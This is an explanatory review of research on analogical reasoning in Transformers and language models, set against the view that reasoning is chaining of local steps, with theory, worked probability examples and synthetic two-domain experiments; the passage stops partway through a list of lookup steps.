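# Analogical reasoning in small Transformers and pretrained language models: whether reasoning is more than chaining local steps

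## The question and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Much research on how such models reason treats reasoning as chaining, or compositional reasoning, which reaches a conclusion by joining known facts through a term they share. For example, if Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father, the shared term Bob lets us conclude that Alice is Carol's grandmother. Analogical reasoning infers something about one item or domain from its similarity to another. For example, the Sun is to the planets as the nucleus of an atom is to its electrons. A planet by itself has almost nothing in common with an electron, but the electrons in Ernest Rutherford's early model of the atom revolve around a heavier body that attracts them, as planets do. A student who knows the solar system can use that similarity to work out how the atom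 behaves.

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning used small models to study whether a model that solves analogies does anything other than join stored facts. They reached different conclusions. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, argue that analogy relies on qualitatively different mechanisms from chaining. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, argue that in a simplified setting two-step chaining can count as a kind of analogy. Part of the disagreement is about words, because the two groups mean slightly different things by "analogy", and "more than chaining" has several senses.

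### Three readings of "more than chaining"

The phrase "more than chaining local steps" can mean that analogy reaches a different kind of conclusion, that the model performs a different computation, or that the answer comes without written steps. Each of these can be true without the others.

The difference in conclusions is logical and can be seen without looking inside a model. If the two facts about Alice and Bob are true, Alice must be Carol's grandmother. But a conclusion about the atom can be wrong even if everything we know about the solar system is true, because their likeness in some respects doesn't guarantee a likeness in another. Physicists did later give up the idea of the orbiting electron. An artificial test can remove this difference, though. If the designer builds two domains that match exactly, and the solver may assume that they do, the right counterpart can follow with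 certainty.

A machine that only looks up one fact after another could still solve some analogies, given one extra rule. Suppose the question is what in the atom corresponds to a planet, and the machine has already paired the Sun with the nucleus. It can go from planet to Sun (a planet revolves around the Sun), from Sun to nucleus (the known pairing) and from nucleus to electron (an electron revolves around the nucleus). Each step uses a stored fact, and each fact shares a term with the next. The only addition is the rule that the last step must follow the same relation as the first, in reverse.

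The reverse is possible as well. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats each relation as a function from one entity to another, which makes a chain of two facts

r₁(r₀(e₀)) = e₂.

If Carol is e₀, "father of" is r₀ and "mother of" is r₁, then the bridge entity e₁ is Bob and the answer e₂ is Alice. The paper treats it as an open question whether a language model identifies Bob as an intermediate step or has encoded "paternal grandmother" as a single relation. Because the form of a question does not reveal how a model answers it, researchers have to measure or disturb the model's internal states. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to look for a representation of relations that is separate from the representation of the people they connect.

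Written steps are the easiest of the three to observe and probably the least informative. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. A model that replies "Alice" at once may still have worked out "Bob" internally as an intermediate step, and a model can also write out an analogy line by line. Minegishi and colleagues describe analogy as a "leap" and contrast it with methods that chain local steps of thought. But their small models answer both kinds of question with a single symbol, so written steps cannot be what separates the two abilities there, and the contentious claim is the one about computation.

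### Gentner's structure-mapping theory

The most influential account of analogy in cognitive science comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), she set out to explain how people get from a statement such as "the hydrogen atom is like our solar system" to specific beliefs about atoms. She calls the familiar domain (here, the solar system) the base and the domain that needs explaining (the atom) the target. A person's knowledge of each domain consists of objects, their attributes, and relations between them. An attribute takes one argument, as in YELLOW(sun), while a relation takes two or more, as in REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun).

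People interpret the analogy by pairing objects in the base with objects in the target, then carrying statements about the base over to the target with the names swapped. They carry over relations, so that REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) becomes REVOLVES AROUND(electron, nucleus), but not attributes such as the sun's yellow color. In an arithmetic example from the same paper, 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great as" matters. When a comparison carries over many attributes along with the relations, as when an astronomer likens another star system to ours, Gentner calls it literal similarity. The theory treats the difference between analogy and literal similarity as a matter of degree.

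People don't carry over every relation either. The Sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, yet people carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner explains this with the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a system connected by higher-order relations, such as CAUSE, which take other relations as their arguments. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit constrain one another through the law of gravitation, but temperature is not part of that system.

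Candidate inferences are statements that hold in the base, connect to the matched system and are missing from the target. For example, someone who knows that the Sun's attraction causes the planets to revolve, and who has paired the Sun with the nucleus and the planets with electrons, can propose that the nucleus's attraction causes the electrons to revolve. Gentner (2025) notes in restating the theory in *Analogy* that such inferences can be wrong, and that people have to check them against what they know of the target.

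One-to-one correspondence, which that restatement lists among the hallmarks of analogy, appeared only in a footnote in 1983, and the footnote allowed exceptions. Crouse, Nakos and colleagues (2020) state the stricter version in *Neural Analogical Matching*. Each element of the base or target may belong to at most one pair. Two statements may correspond only if their arguments also correspond, in the same order, a condition called parallel connectivity. If "the Sun attracts the planet" pairs with "the nucleus attracts the electron", then Sun must pair with nucleus and planet with electron. A hearer who does not know which objects correspond can also work in the other direction, since an object's place in the pattern of relations can be enough to identify its counterpart.

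### Bartha's schema

Philosophers more often treat analogy as a form of argument. Paul Bartha sets out the usual pattern in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). If a source S resembles a target T in known ways, and S has a further feature Q, then T plausibly has Q too, or something like it. In one of Bartha's examples, a researcher named Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine in 1934 and noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S shape. Until then only morphine had done that. Schaumann conjectured that meperidine would also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed it.

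Bad analogical arguments fit the pattern as easily as good ones, and according to Bartha nobody has found an acceptable rule for valid analogical inference. Structure alone will not supply one. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which lends some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Life was more likely on the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than it is on Mars today, because cold works against life. Yet the systematicity principle favours life on present-day Mars, which is frozen and so matches Antarctica more systematically. An analogy's strength depends on whether the shared features make the conclusion more likely, less likely, or neither.

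Xu and colleagues build their training data on this schema and regard it as consistent with Gentner's theory, but the fit is loose. In their running example, pikas have feathers, finches have feathers, and pikas are birds, so finches are birds. (A pika is really a small mammal, but the score depends only on whether the model transfers the property.) Having feathers is effectively an attribute, although it is written as a relation, and on Gentner's scale the comparison is closer to literal similarity than to analogy. Minegishi and colleagues stay closer to Gentner by using two domains that share a pattern of relations but no entities. However, they ask the model only to pair entities across the domains, such as the Sun with the nucleus, and don't test the candidate inferences that the pairing would support. Xu's group therefore tests property transfer between similar things and Minegishi's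 tests role matching, so a result about one ability need not hold for the other.

### How a Transformer produces an answer

Both groups study Transformers, the design behind most current language models, or simplified versions of them. A Transformer works on tokens. In ordinary text these are words or fragments of words, while in an artificial task each entity and each relation can have its own token. The model stores a vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Given the prompt "Carol father", it first replaces the two tokens with their embeddings.

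Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the standard description of what follows. Each position in the text has a running vector, its hidden state, and a stack of layers updates that vector one after another. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. At the position of "father" the model computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, then adds in a weighted mix of what it finds there:

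new xᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼW.

Here xᵢ is the vector at position i, the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and sum to 1 over the positions j up to i, and W is a matrix of learned numbers. Most models run several such operations, called heads, in parallel. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds its result to that vector too. Some researchers compare this step to a memory lookup.

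The "xᵢ +" in the formula is a residual connection. Each layer adds to the old vector instead of overwriting it, so the original embedding stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running sum as a channel through which all the layers communicate. In chaining, an early layer could use this channel to add information about Bob, and a later layer could use that information to look up Bob's mother.

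After the last layer, the model uses a second set of vectors, the unembeddings, again one for each token. It scores each token by multiplying the final vector and the token's unembedding number by number and adding up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. To train the model, researchers give it prompts with known answers and compute a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 50 percent and 0.01 at 99 percent. An algorithm then slightly adjusts every learned number in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts the right answers in the training examples, so any success on a fact outside those examples is a by-product.

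A Transformer has one vector for reading a token in (its embedding) and another for predicting it (its unembedding), and Elhage and colleagues warn against assuming that unembedding simply undoes embedding. To chain "Carol's father is Bob" with "Bob's mother is Alice", the model has to connect Bob as an output in the first fact with Bob as an input in the second. Unless the designers make the two vectors the same, the architecture doesn't guarantee this connection.

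Language models often fail to combine facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies in which models answer each single question correctly but miss the combined one, sometimes because an early layer retrieves the bridge entity and later layers do not use it. Models also struggle when they don't have to recall the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put everything needed into the prompt: three birth years, three statements each linking two people born in the same year, and a question that required following one link. Even with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers) and a trillion tokens of training text, no model reliably beat the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. The Transformers of that size reached about 50 percent, but 500 tokens of background text removed most of their lead. So even if analogy turned out to be chaining, it would not be a trivial skill.

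### Why researchers train small models on invented facts

Large language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to tell whether a model worked out an analogy or reproduced one from its training text. Many textbooks, for example, compare the atom to the solar system. Gentner describes a dispute of this kind over GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. One study found that GPT-3 did well on a set of analogy problems, but a later study found that GPT-3 and its successor GPT-4 did substantially worse than people on similar problems that were not in the training data.

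Ordinary test questions also mix several abilities. Xu and colleagues cite a benchmark question that asks what a parent tells a child who has played with a lot of toys, where the correct answer is to clean the room. Answering it requires both a generalisation about toys and mess and a guess at the parent's most likely reaction, so a correct answer is poor evidence of either ability.

Training a small model from scratch on invented facts avoids both problems. The entities are arbitrary symbols, and the researchers write every fact and can hold out some that follow from the rest. A model that gets a held-out fact right cannot have memorised it. The researchers can also vary one condition at a time, such as the number of entities or the share of facts they withhold, and inspect every vector at any point in training. Elhage and colleagues similarly started with Transformers of at most two layers,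 when GPT-3 had 96, because they wanted models simple enough to analyse piece by piece.

These tasks leave out much of what makes analogy hard elsewhere. In the main task of Minegishi and colleagues, a special token marks when the model should give a counterpart, the two domains match perfectly, and every entity has a relation to every other entity in its domain. Real analogies are rarely marked, and the match is usually partial. In the group's side experiments, models could still learn the analogy without the special token, though with more difficulty, and they did worse as the match between the domains became noisier. Xu and colleagues simplify the model as well as the data. Their main proofs concern a single attention block followed by a linear layer.

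Invented tasks also leave out the search for an analogy. A small model trained on only two domains does not have to find a suitable case among many. Gentner divides analogical transfer into retrieving a suitable case from memory, mapping it onto the new one, and evaluating the result. People often fail at retrieval. In one experiment, participants had to argue by analogy for a course of action in scenarios that paralleled popular films they had seen. Seventy percent used the relevant film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when the surface resemblance was low.

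## Why chaining helps, and when analogies need it

Writing out intermediate steps gives a language model no new information about the world, yet it often improves the answer. One explanation is that a few familiar steps can be combined to solve a huge number of unfamiliar problems. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) illustrates this with multiplication. Suppose a model is trained only on products of single digits, multiplication by ten, and addition. The problem 7 × 26 is outside that training, but the model can solve it through 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. If reasoning is just chaining, the same explanation applies to much harder problems. An apparent leap would be a series of steps the model had already learned, and the model would need no separate ability to carry structure between domains.

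### The locality hypothesis

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, turned this idea into a testable hypothesis about training data. A document usually covers a few closely related topics, so facts about closely related things tend to appear together more often than facts about distantly related ones. For example, a Wikipedia page on a country names its capital, and a page on a city describes its climate, but a country's page seldom describes its capital's climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital should therefore do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris. Prystawski and colleagues call this property of the data "locality", and suggest that people benefit from step-by-step thought for a similar reason, since we only experience what is near us in time and space.

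The mathematics is a standard rule of probability. Suppose the training data contains many examples of A with B and of B with C, but none of A with C. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C|A) = Σ_B P(C|B) P(B|A),

where P(C|A) is the probability of C given A, and the sum runs over every value B can take. Let each variable be 0 or 1, and let neighbours agree 90 percent of the time. If A is 1, then B is probably 1 as well, and so is C. But C can also be 1 after two disagreements, so we add the two routes:

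P(C=1|A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A model can learn every number on the right from its training data, even though no example shows A and C together. But A must affect C only through B. If A also affected C directly, the sum would give the wrong answer however well the model had learned the individual links.

### The reasoning-gap theorem

Prystawski and colleagues proved that an idealised learner does better with intermediate steps. Their variables form a chain in which each one depends only on the one before it, and each training example gives the values of two neighbours and nothing else. The learner is whichever probability distribution q minimises

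R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q).

H(p, q) is the average loss on the training examples, and H(u, q) is the average loss on sequences drawn uniformly at random. The random sequences pull every estimate towards an even guess, which is 1/k for a variable with k possible values. For two neighbours, the learner's estimate is a mixture of the true probability and the even guess. For variables further apart, no training example directly shows how they are related, so the learner's direct answer is the even guess.

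In the example above, suppose the mixture gives the truth a weight of 0.75. The learner then estimates that neighbours agree with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, and by going through B it gets

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The true answer is 0.82 and the direct answer is 0.5, so the intermediate step cuts the error from 0.32 to 0.14. By the theorem, for any two variables that are not neighbours, the estimate that goes through the variables between them has a lower squared bias than the direct estimate, except when the true answer is 0.5 and both estimates are right. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth. The authors call the difference in squared bias a reasoning gap. This gap narrows over long chains because each link multiplies the weight on the truth by another number below 1.

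The proof also requires the probabilities of C given B to be doubly stochastic. They always add up to 1 over the values of C, but they must also add up to 1 over the values of B. The example meets this condition, but most real dependencies would not. According to the paper, the condition could be relaxed if the learner fell back on how common each value of C is overall, instead of on an even guess. The Transformers trained in the paper did behave roughly like that, although the theorem doesn't explain why.

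A more serious limitation for studying analogy is that the theorem rules out any transfer between pairs of variables. The idealised learner in effect keeps a separate table for each pair, so nothing it learns about one pair can improve its direct answer about another. A Transformer uses the same learned parameters for every pair, so it could in principle treat an unfamiliar pair like a familiar one that resembles it, which would be a form of analogy. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether real Transformers show a reasoning gap.

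### The Bayes-net experiment

To find out, Prystawski and colleagues used Bayes nets, networks in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. They generated 100 networks, each with 100 two-valued variables and 100 random links, and kept 10. In each network they chose 25 pairs of variables that had no direct link but strongly predicted each other, and never put both variables of a pair in the same training sample. They trained a Transformer with 10 layers and about 33 million parameters on a million samples from each network. In the local condition, a sample listed the values of one randomly chosen variable and its near neighbours in the network, with a fifth of them left out at random.

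The researchers compared three ways of getting a probability for a held-out pair:

- In direct prediction, the model gives the probability of the target variable straight after reading the observed one.
- In scaffolded generation, the researchers supply a list of relevant intermediate variables and the model fills in their values first.
- In free generation, the model itself chooses which variables to write down before it reaches the target.

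The researchers averaged ten runs whenever the model wrote intermediate values, because those values vary randomly between runs. With only one or two runs, this noise made the step-by-step estimates worse than direct prediction.

After local training, scaffolded and free generation were almost equally accurate on the held-out pairs, and both were significantly more accurate than direct prediction. In 70 percent of cases, the variables produced in free generation accounted for all of the observed variable's influence on the target. Generating the same number of irrelevant variables didn't help, so the extra text alone does not explain the benefit. Direct prediction was already almost perfect for strongly related pairs that had appeared together in training, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004.

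Two control conditions linked the benefit of intermediate steps to locality. When each training sample listed nearly all the variables, intermediate steps brought no substantial gain. When the samples grouped variables by the links of a different network, variables that appeared together mostly had little influence on each other, so the model had no reliable steps to chain. Local training also needed less data. After about 200 million tokens, the locally trained model with free generation predicted as accurately as a model trained on about 650 million tokens of full samples that included the test pairs.

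The experiment shows that chaining can fill gaps in the training data, but the researchers chose conditions that favoured it. They selected pairs with strong dependencies because otherwise a model could have scored well by ignoring the observed variable. Some evidence suggests that real reasoning text has a similar local structure. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) compared vectors representing pieces of reasoning with vectors from the training data, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Single steps had a similarity of 0.935 to the training data, while whole solutions had only 0.760.

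### Combining separately learned facts in language models

Full-sized language models partly fit the locality hypothesis. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". When the two facts were in separate training documents, the models could recall each one and combine them in writing. Without written steps, they named the birthplace of Russ's spouse no more often than chance. Llama 3 8B answered some of these questions without written steps when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt.

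Another of their experiments fits less well with a strict version of the hypothesis. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B an invented fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked a question that combined it with a fact the model had already learned, such as who created that person's favourite language. No document linked the invented person to the creator, but the model answered about 20 percent of these questions correctly without written steps. It got about 65 percent right when asked only for the real-world fact. So separating the two facts in the training data makes direct answers unreliable but does not always prevent correct ones.

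Balesni and colleagues suspect that the cause is a mismatch between a token's output and input roles. The vector that lets the model answer "Hay" may not work for looking up Hay's birthplace. Writing the name down solves this because the model then reads it as an ordinary input token. (Identity bridges, training examples that map an entity to itself, address the same mismatch.) On this account, the benefit of written steps has little to do with whether A and C appeared together.

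Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, got an even more discouraging result for chaining without written steps. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered up to 97 percent of single-fact questions correctly but about 1 percent of two-step questions. Adding two-step examples about some of the people raised accuracy on new questions about those people to as much as 76 percent. Accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2 percent in all nine formats the researchers tried. The models seem to have learned associations for particular people rather than a general procedure for joining facts. Karmim and colleagues also cite work by Yao and colleagues in which models learned to join several facts without writing the steps, but needed exponentially more training data as the number of steps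 grew.

Written chains have limits too. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) varied how many steps the training problems required, and found that models did well on problems with step counts seen in training but failed on problems with other step counts. The case for chaining is therefore strongest when a problem breaks into familiar steps and the model can write them down. It is less clear whether an analogy can be broken up this way.

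### Near and far analogies

Psychologists call an analogy near when its two halves come from similar domains and far when they don't. In *Differential effects of semantic distance, distractor salience, and relations in verbal analogy*, Jones, Kmiecik and colleagues (2022) give bowl : dish :: spoon : silverware as a near analogy and wrench : tool :: sad : mood as a far one. They tested 241 students on 30 near and 30 far problems, and the students were more accurate on the near ones. Distance mattered less when the relation was "is a kind of" than when it was cause or composition.

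Language models show a similar effect. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the same problems to GPT-3 and found that its odds of answering correctly were about three times as high on the near ones. They also asked GPT-3 which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. It did better than chance when the stories involved similar characters and objects, but not reliably when they didn't. GPT-4 did better on both kinds in an early test. Far analogies can still be difficult for newer models. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *ARCANA*, found a clear gap between language models and people on problems that require mapping real-world objects or physical phenomena onto transformations of an abstract grid.

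The locality hypothesis can explain this effect, because the words in a far analogy seldom occur together in text. Jones and colleagues instead argue that similar domains make it easier to see which items correspond, so people working on a far analogy have only the relations to go on. These explanations are hard to separate using verbal analogy problems, because people tend to write about similar things in the same places. Jones and colleagues even sorted their problems into near and far using a measure based on which words occur together in text.

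### Analogies on a hidden grid

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks*, separated the two by inventing a domain where they could set how often items occurred together. They placed arbitrary tokens on a 5-by-5 grid and never gave the model the positions. The relation between two tokens is the displacement from one to the other, and A : B :: C : D is a valid analogy if both pairs have the same displacement. If A is at (1, 1) and B at (2, 3), the displacement is one across and two up, so from C at (3, 2) the answer is the token at (4, 4). In symbols,

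r = b − a and d = c + r,

where the lower-case letters are positions on the grid. The model got A, B and C and had to predict D.

The researchers also divided the tokens into two groups. They varied a locality parameter, λ, from 0.9 to 1 to control how strongly analogies within a group outnumbered analogies between groups in training. A tenth of the training data contained written steps in a fixed format, first "A B → r" and then "C r → D", where r is a token that stands for a particular displacement. In separate exercises, the model was given r and C and had to produce only D. The researchers held out 798 of the 158,952 problems for testing. They trained a 12-layer Transformer ten times, each from a different random starting point.

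The models did well on held-out analogies within a group, with or without written steps, so they had learned something equivalent to the hidden grid. When λ was above 0.999, they struggled to answer analogies between groups directly but solved them when they wrote the steps. Rarity alone does not explain this, because the models could apply a relation that only puts brackets around a token, as in A : [A] :: C : [C], across groups without written steps. They had trouble only when the relation depended on the hidden positions.

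At the threshold, a λ of 0.999, only about one training analogy in a thousand crosses the groups. Each model processed 12.8 million training sequences (50,000 batches of 256), so it could have been trained on the order of ten thousand such analogies, counting repeats. When cross-group examples were more common than one in a thousand, the models could solve the analogies directly. The result supports locality as a possible cause of the distance effect, but also suggests that a Transformer can connect two domains without written steps if a small share of its training examples link them.

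### Word analogies in five Llama models

Russin and colleagues then gave the 60 word analogies from Jones and colleagues to five models from Meta's Llama family. Each prompt contained ten solved examples. In the step-by-step version, each example also stated the relation, such as that an accountant is a kind of profession, and then asked what a carrot is a kind of. All five models did better on near analogies than on far ones. Written steps tended to help with the far analogies, as the locality hypothesis predicts, but the size of the effect varied by model, and the steps made Llama2-70b perform worse. The researchers say it is hard to draw strong conclusions from this. All five models were nearly perfect on the bracket relation regardless of distance.

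Even a consistent improvement would not show that the models were chaining. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) gave models ready-made explanations and scrambled them in various ways. Explanations with their words in random order still led to better answers than no explanation, and much of the benefit came from the choice of words and from short phrases. A sentence such as "an accountant is a kind of profession" might therefore help partly by putting useful words into the prompt. This objection applies less to the grid experiment, because its written steps contain only one token that isn't already in the problem or the answer.

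Russin and colleagues also tested whether sequential thought helps by reducing interference, a possible benefit that doesn't depend on what appeared together in training. People had to solve two analogies at once, such as library : book :: stable : horse and story : building :: layer : cake, without knowing whether "library" went with "book" or with "building". In experiments with 26 and 54 participants, people were slower and less accurate when the wrong pairing was the more similar one, and they switched more often between displays of the two pairings. Access to these displays did not raise accuracy overall. People who spent more time on the correct pairing did better, but Russin and colleagues note in a shorter paper on the first experiment that they did not establish which caused which. Interference also impaired the best Llama models, and asking them to write out both pairings made them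 do worse.

### Whether a two-step analogy is a chain

The written solution to a grid analogy has the same form as the chaining formula. If D depends on A and B only through their relation, then

P(D|A,B,C) = Σ_r P(D|C,r) P(r|A,B).

The relation r takes the place of the middle term B in the earlier formula. If the analogy's A and B belong to one group and its C and D to the other, each written line stays within a single group, so each line is local even though the whole analogy is not. The researchers held out whole problems, so both lines could still have appeared separately in training problems. A written solution could then be ordinary chaining, with two lookups joined by the shared term r.

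This works only because the designers gave each displacement its own token r and used the same token in both groups. If each group had a separate set of relation tokens, the model could still get from A and B to a relation token, but it could not apply that token to C without knowing which token in the second set corresponds to it. Finding this correspondence is a problem of analogy, and the written steps would not solve it. Gentner's theory also relies on shared relations, since "revolves around" has to apply to both planets and electrons, but people often have to work out that two differently described relations are the same.

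The experiment therefore gives good evidence that an analogy can be split into extracting a relation and applying it, at least when the relation has a common name. Psychologists proposed similar divisions long before language models. Jones and colleagues list four component processes: inferring the relation in the first pair, mapping the corresponding items, transferring the relation to the second pair and selecting an answer. They also cite eye-tracking studies in which people looked first at A and B. But a solver doesn't necessarily go through a task's stages in order, even if the task can be divided that way. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review that divides analogy into five processes, notes that they need not be independent or happen step by step.

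One theory of why written steps help depends on whether the steps follow the same rule. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) analyses an idealised model that learns from worked examples in its prompt by counting which outcome most often follows each state. If all T steps of a problem follow the same rule, each worked example gives T observations of that rule, so the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. If the steps follow different rules, the observations can't be pooled and this advantage disappears, although steps can still help when each one is much less ambiguous than the whole problem. A path of repeated "parent of" links has the advantage because every step follows the same rule. An analogy doesn't, because extracting a relation and applying it are different operations, so any benefit from writing out those steps must come from something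 else, such as locality.

Russin and colleagues measured only whether the outputs were right, so it remains unknown how the grid models found their direct answers. A model that predicts D directly might compute something like r in its early layers and apply it to C in later ones. Or its vectors might be arranged like the grid, so that it can find the answer by adding and subtracting positions without looking up a relation separately. The training may have encouraged the two-stage method, since it included written chains and exercises in applying r.

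## A synthetic test with two matching domains

In their grid experiment, Russin and colleagues asked a model for the fourth item of an analogy. Researchers have long used another kind of test. They train a network on facts about two domains that have the same pattern of relations but no members in common, then check whether it has learned how the domains match.

### Hinton's two family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, and broke them down into facts of the form (person, relationship, person). He trained a network to produce the second person from the first person and the relationship. Each person was input as a single active unit, so no two people's inputs were more alike than any other two. Any similarity the network learned between Christopher, at the top of the English tree,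 and Roberto, in the same position in the Italian tree, therefore had to come from training.

Hinton wanted the network to discover features that the facts never mention, such as a person's age. If one unit is active for all old people, the network can store just once, instead of couple by couple, that husbands and wives are about the same age. It can then make a sensible guess about the husband of someone new. Hinton called such a regularity a micro-inference.

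Melz (1992), in *Developing Microfeatures by Analogy*, tested whether knowledge would carry over between an English and an Italian family tree. Each tree has 12 people linked by 12 types of relationship, which give 52 facts. Melz trained Hinton's network on all the English facts and all but four of the Italian ones. The network reproduced every training fact but failed on all four held-out facts. Its internal vectors loosely separated the English from the Italians but had little structure within each family, as if it had memorised the people one by one.

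Melz then built the correspondence into the network. ACME, an existing program for finding analogies, supplied the pairs, such as Christopher and Roberto. Melz made the two people in each pair share all their connection weights except those of one unit, which marked the family. In effect, each person's vector now had a part for the role and a part for the family. After training on the same facts, the network got all four missing facts right.

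The test is small, with only four facts, and Melz warned that even passing it would not prove that a network was using analogy. A network that had learned that a sister is a female of about the same age could infer that Sophia is Alfonso's sister without using the English tree. Failure is easier to interpret, because a network that cannot fill the gaps is not using the other tree.

Blank (1997), in *Learning to See Analogies*, trained a network called Analogator on analogies themselves. Given a source with one element picked out, it had to pick out the corresponding element of a target. In the family version, it might have to find the Italian who corresponds to Margaret. In one experiment, Blank trained the network on analogies between an English family and four others, and between an African family and the same four, then tested it on analogies between the English and African families. This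 is a stricter test than leaving out a few facts, but a network could in principle pass it by chaining, going from the English family to one of the four and from there to the African family.

Family relationships remained a test case for new methods. In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton reported that their method generalised better on a family task than any previously published method.

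### Wrong answers that force a comparison

Melz's warning also applies to larger experiments, as Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019) found with visual puzzles in *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*. Each puzzle shows three panels that follow a rule in one domain, such as a steadily rising number of shapes. The model then sees two panels from a target domain, such as the colour of lines, and chooses which of four candidate panels continues them by the same rule. The puzzles used four rules and seven domains.

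The researchers compared two ways of choosing the wrong candidates. In normal training, they drew wrong candidates at random from the target domain. In contrastive training, every wrong candidate completed the target sequence according to some other rule, so the model needed the first three panels to identify the right rule. They then tested the models on domains that had appeared in training but had not been paired with each other. On questions with contrasting candidates, the contrastively trained model got 83 percent right and the normally trained one 58 percent.

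A model trained normally but without the first three panels still reached 97 percent accuracy, although there is no analogy to draw without those panels. Under contrastive training, removing the same panels lowered accuracy to 32 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. A high score on an analogy test is therefore little evidence of analogical reasoning until someone has checked how well a model can score without the analogy.

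### The task of Minegishi and colleagues

Minegishi and colleagues reduce the two-domain test to arbitrary symbols. They divide the entities into two disjoint sets of equal size, E₁ and E₂. Within E₁, an arrow runs from every entity to every other entity. Each arrow has a relation label drawn at random from a set R, but arrows leaving the same entity must have different labels so that a source and a relation never lead to more than one target.

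A one-to-one mapping F assigns each entity in E₁ a counterpart in E₂. The second domain then copies all the labels of the first:

r(F(x), F(y)) = r(x, y) for every two different entities x and y in E₁.

The two domains are labelled graphs with the same structure, and r(x, y) is the label on the arrow from x to y. Minegishi and colleagues call F a functor, after the structure-preserving mappings of category theory.

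The model learns from three types of fact:

- An atomic fact has three tokens, the source, the relation and the target.
- A compositional fact has four tokens, which are the source, two relations and the entity reached by following them in order. It omits the entity in the middle.
- An analogical fact has three tokens, an entity from E₁, a special token f, and the entity's counterpart in E₂.

The training loss covers only the last token of each fact, so the model is trained to predict targets and counterparts, but not sources or relations.

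For the compositional test, the researchers withhold some four-token facts from training but keep the two atomic facts that each one combines. For the analogical test, they withhold some of the facts containing f. The model then receives an entity and f, and must produce a counterpart it has never been shown for that entity.

By default there are 20 entities, 10 in each domain, and R contains 10,000 labels. Each domain has 10 × 9 = 90 atomic facts and 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 two-step paths through three different entities. There are only 10 analogical facts. The researchers withhold a tenth of the compositional facts and a tenth of the analogical ones.

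The formal definition includes atomic facts only for the first domain, but training almost certainly included those of the second. Otherwise a withheld counterpart would appear nowhere in the training data, and the model could not learn about it. The models' lower accuracy when the match is noisy also suggests that they learned from the copies, since errors in the copied labels could hardly matter otherwise.

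### An example with three entities

Suppose the first domain contains a, b and c, the second contains p, q and s, and F maps a to p, b to q and c to s. Each domain has six arrows:

| Relation | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | a → b | p → q |
| r₂ | a → c | p → s |
| r₃ | b → a | q → p |
| r₄ | b → c | q → s |
| r₅ | c → a | s → p |
| r₆ | c → b | s → q |

The training data contains all twelve atomic facts, such as "b r₄ c" and "q r₄ s". It also contains most of the compositional facts and two of the three analogical ones, "a f p" and "b f q".

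For the compositional test, suppose "a r₁ r₄ c" is withheld. Given "a r₁ r₄", the model should answer c, because r₁ leads from a to b and r₄ leads from b to c. For the analogical test, suppose "c f s" is withheld. No training example contains both c and s, but given "c f", the model should answer s, because s has the same place in the second domain as c has in the first. For instance, r₄ leads from b to c in the first domain and from b's counterpart, q, to s in the second.

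Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a model must capture the relational structure of each domain to pass this second test, but the definitions leave open other ways to pass. The following analysis is an inference from the task's design, not a finding of the paper.

### The answer follows from stored facts

A solver that knows the two domains match can derive the missing counterpart from single facts. For an entity x, it takes three lookups:

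1. Find an entity y and a relation r such that "y r x" is an atomic fact.
2. Find y's counterpart, F(y), from an analogical fact.
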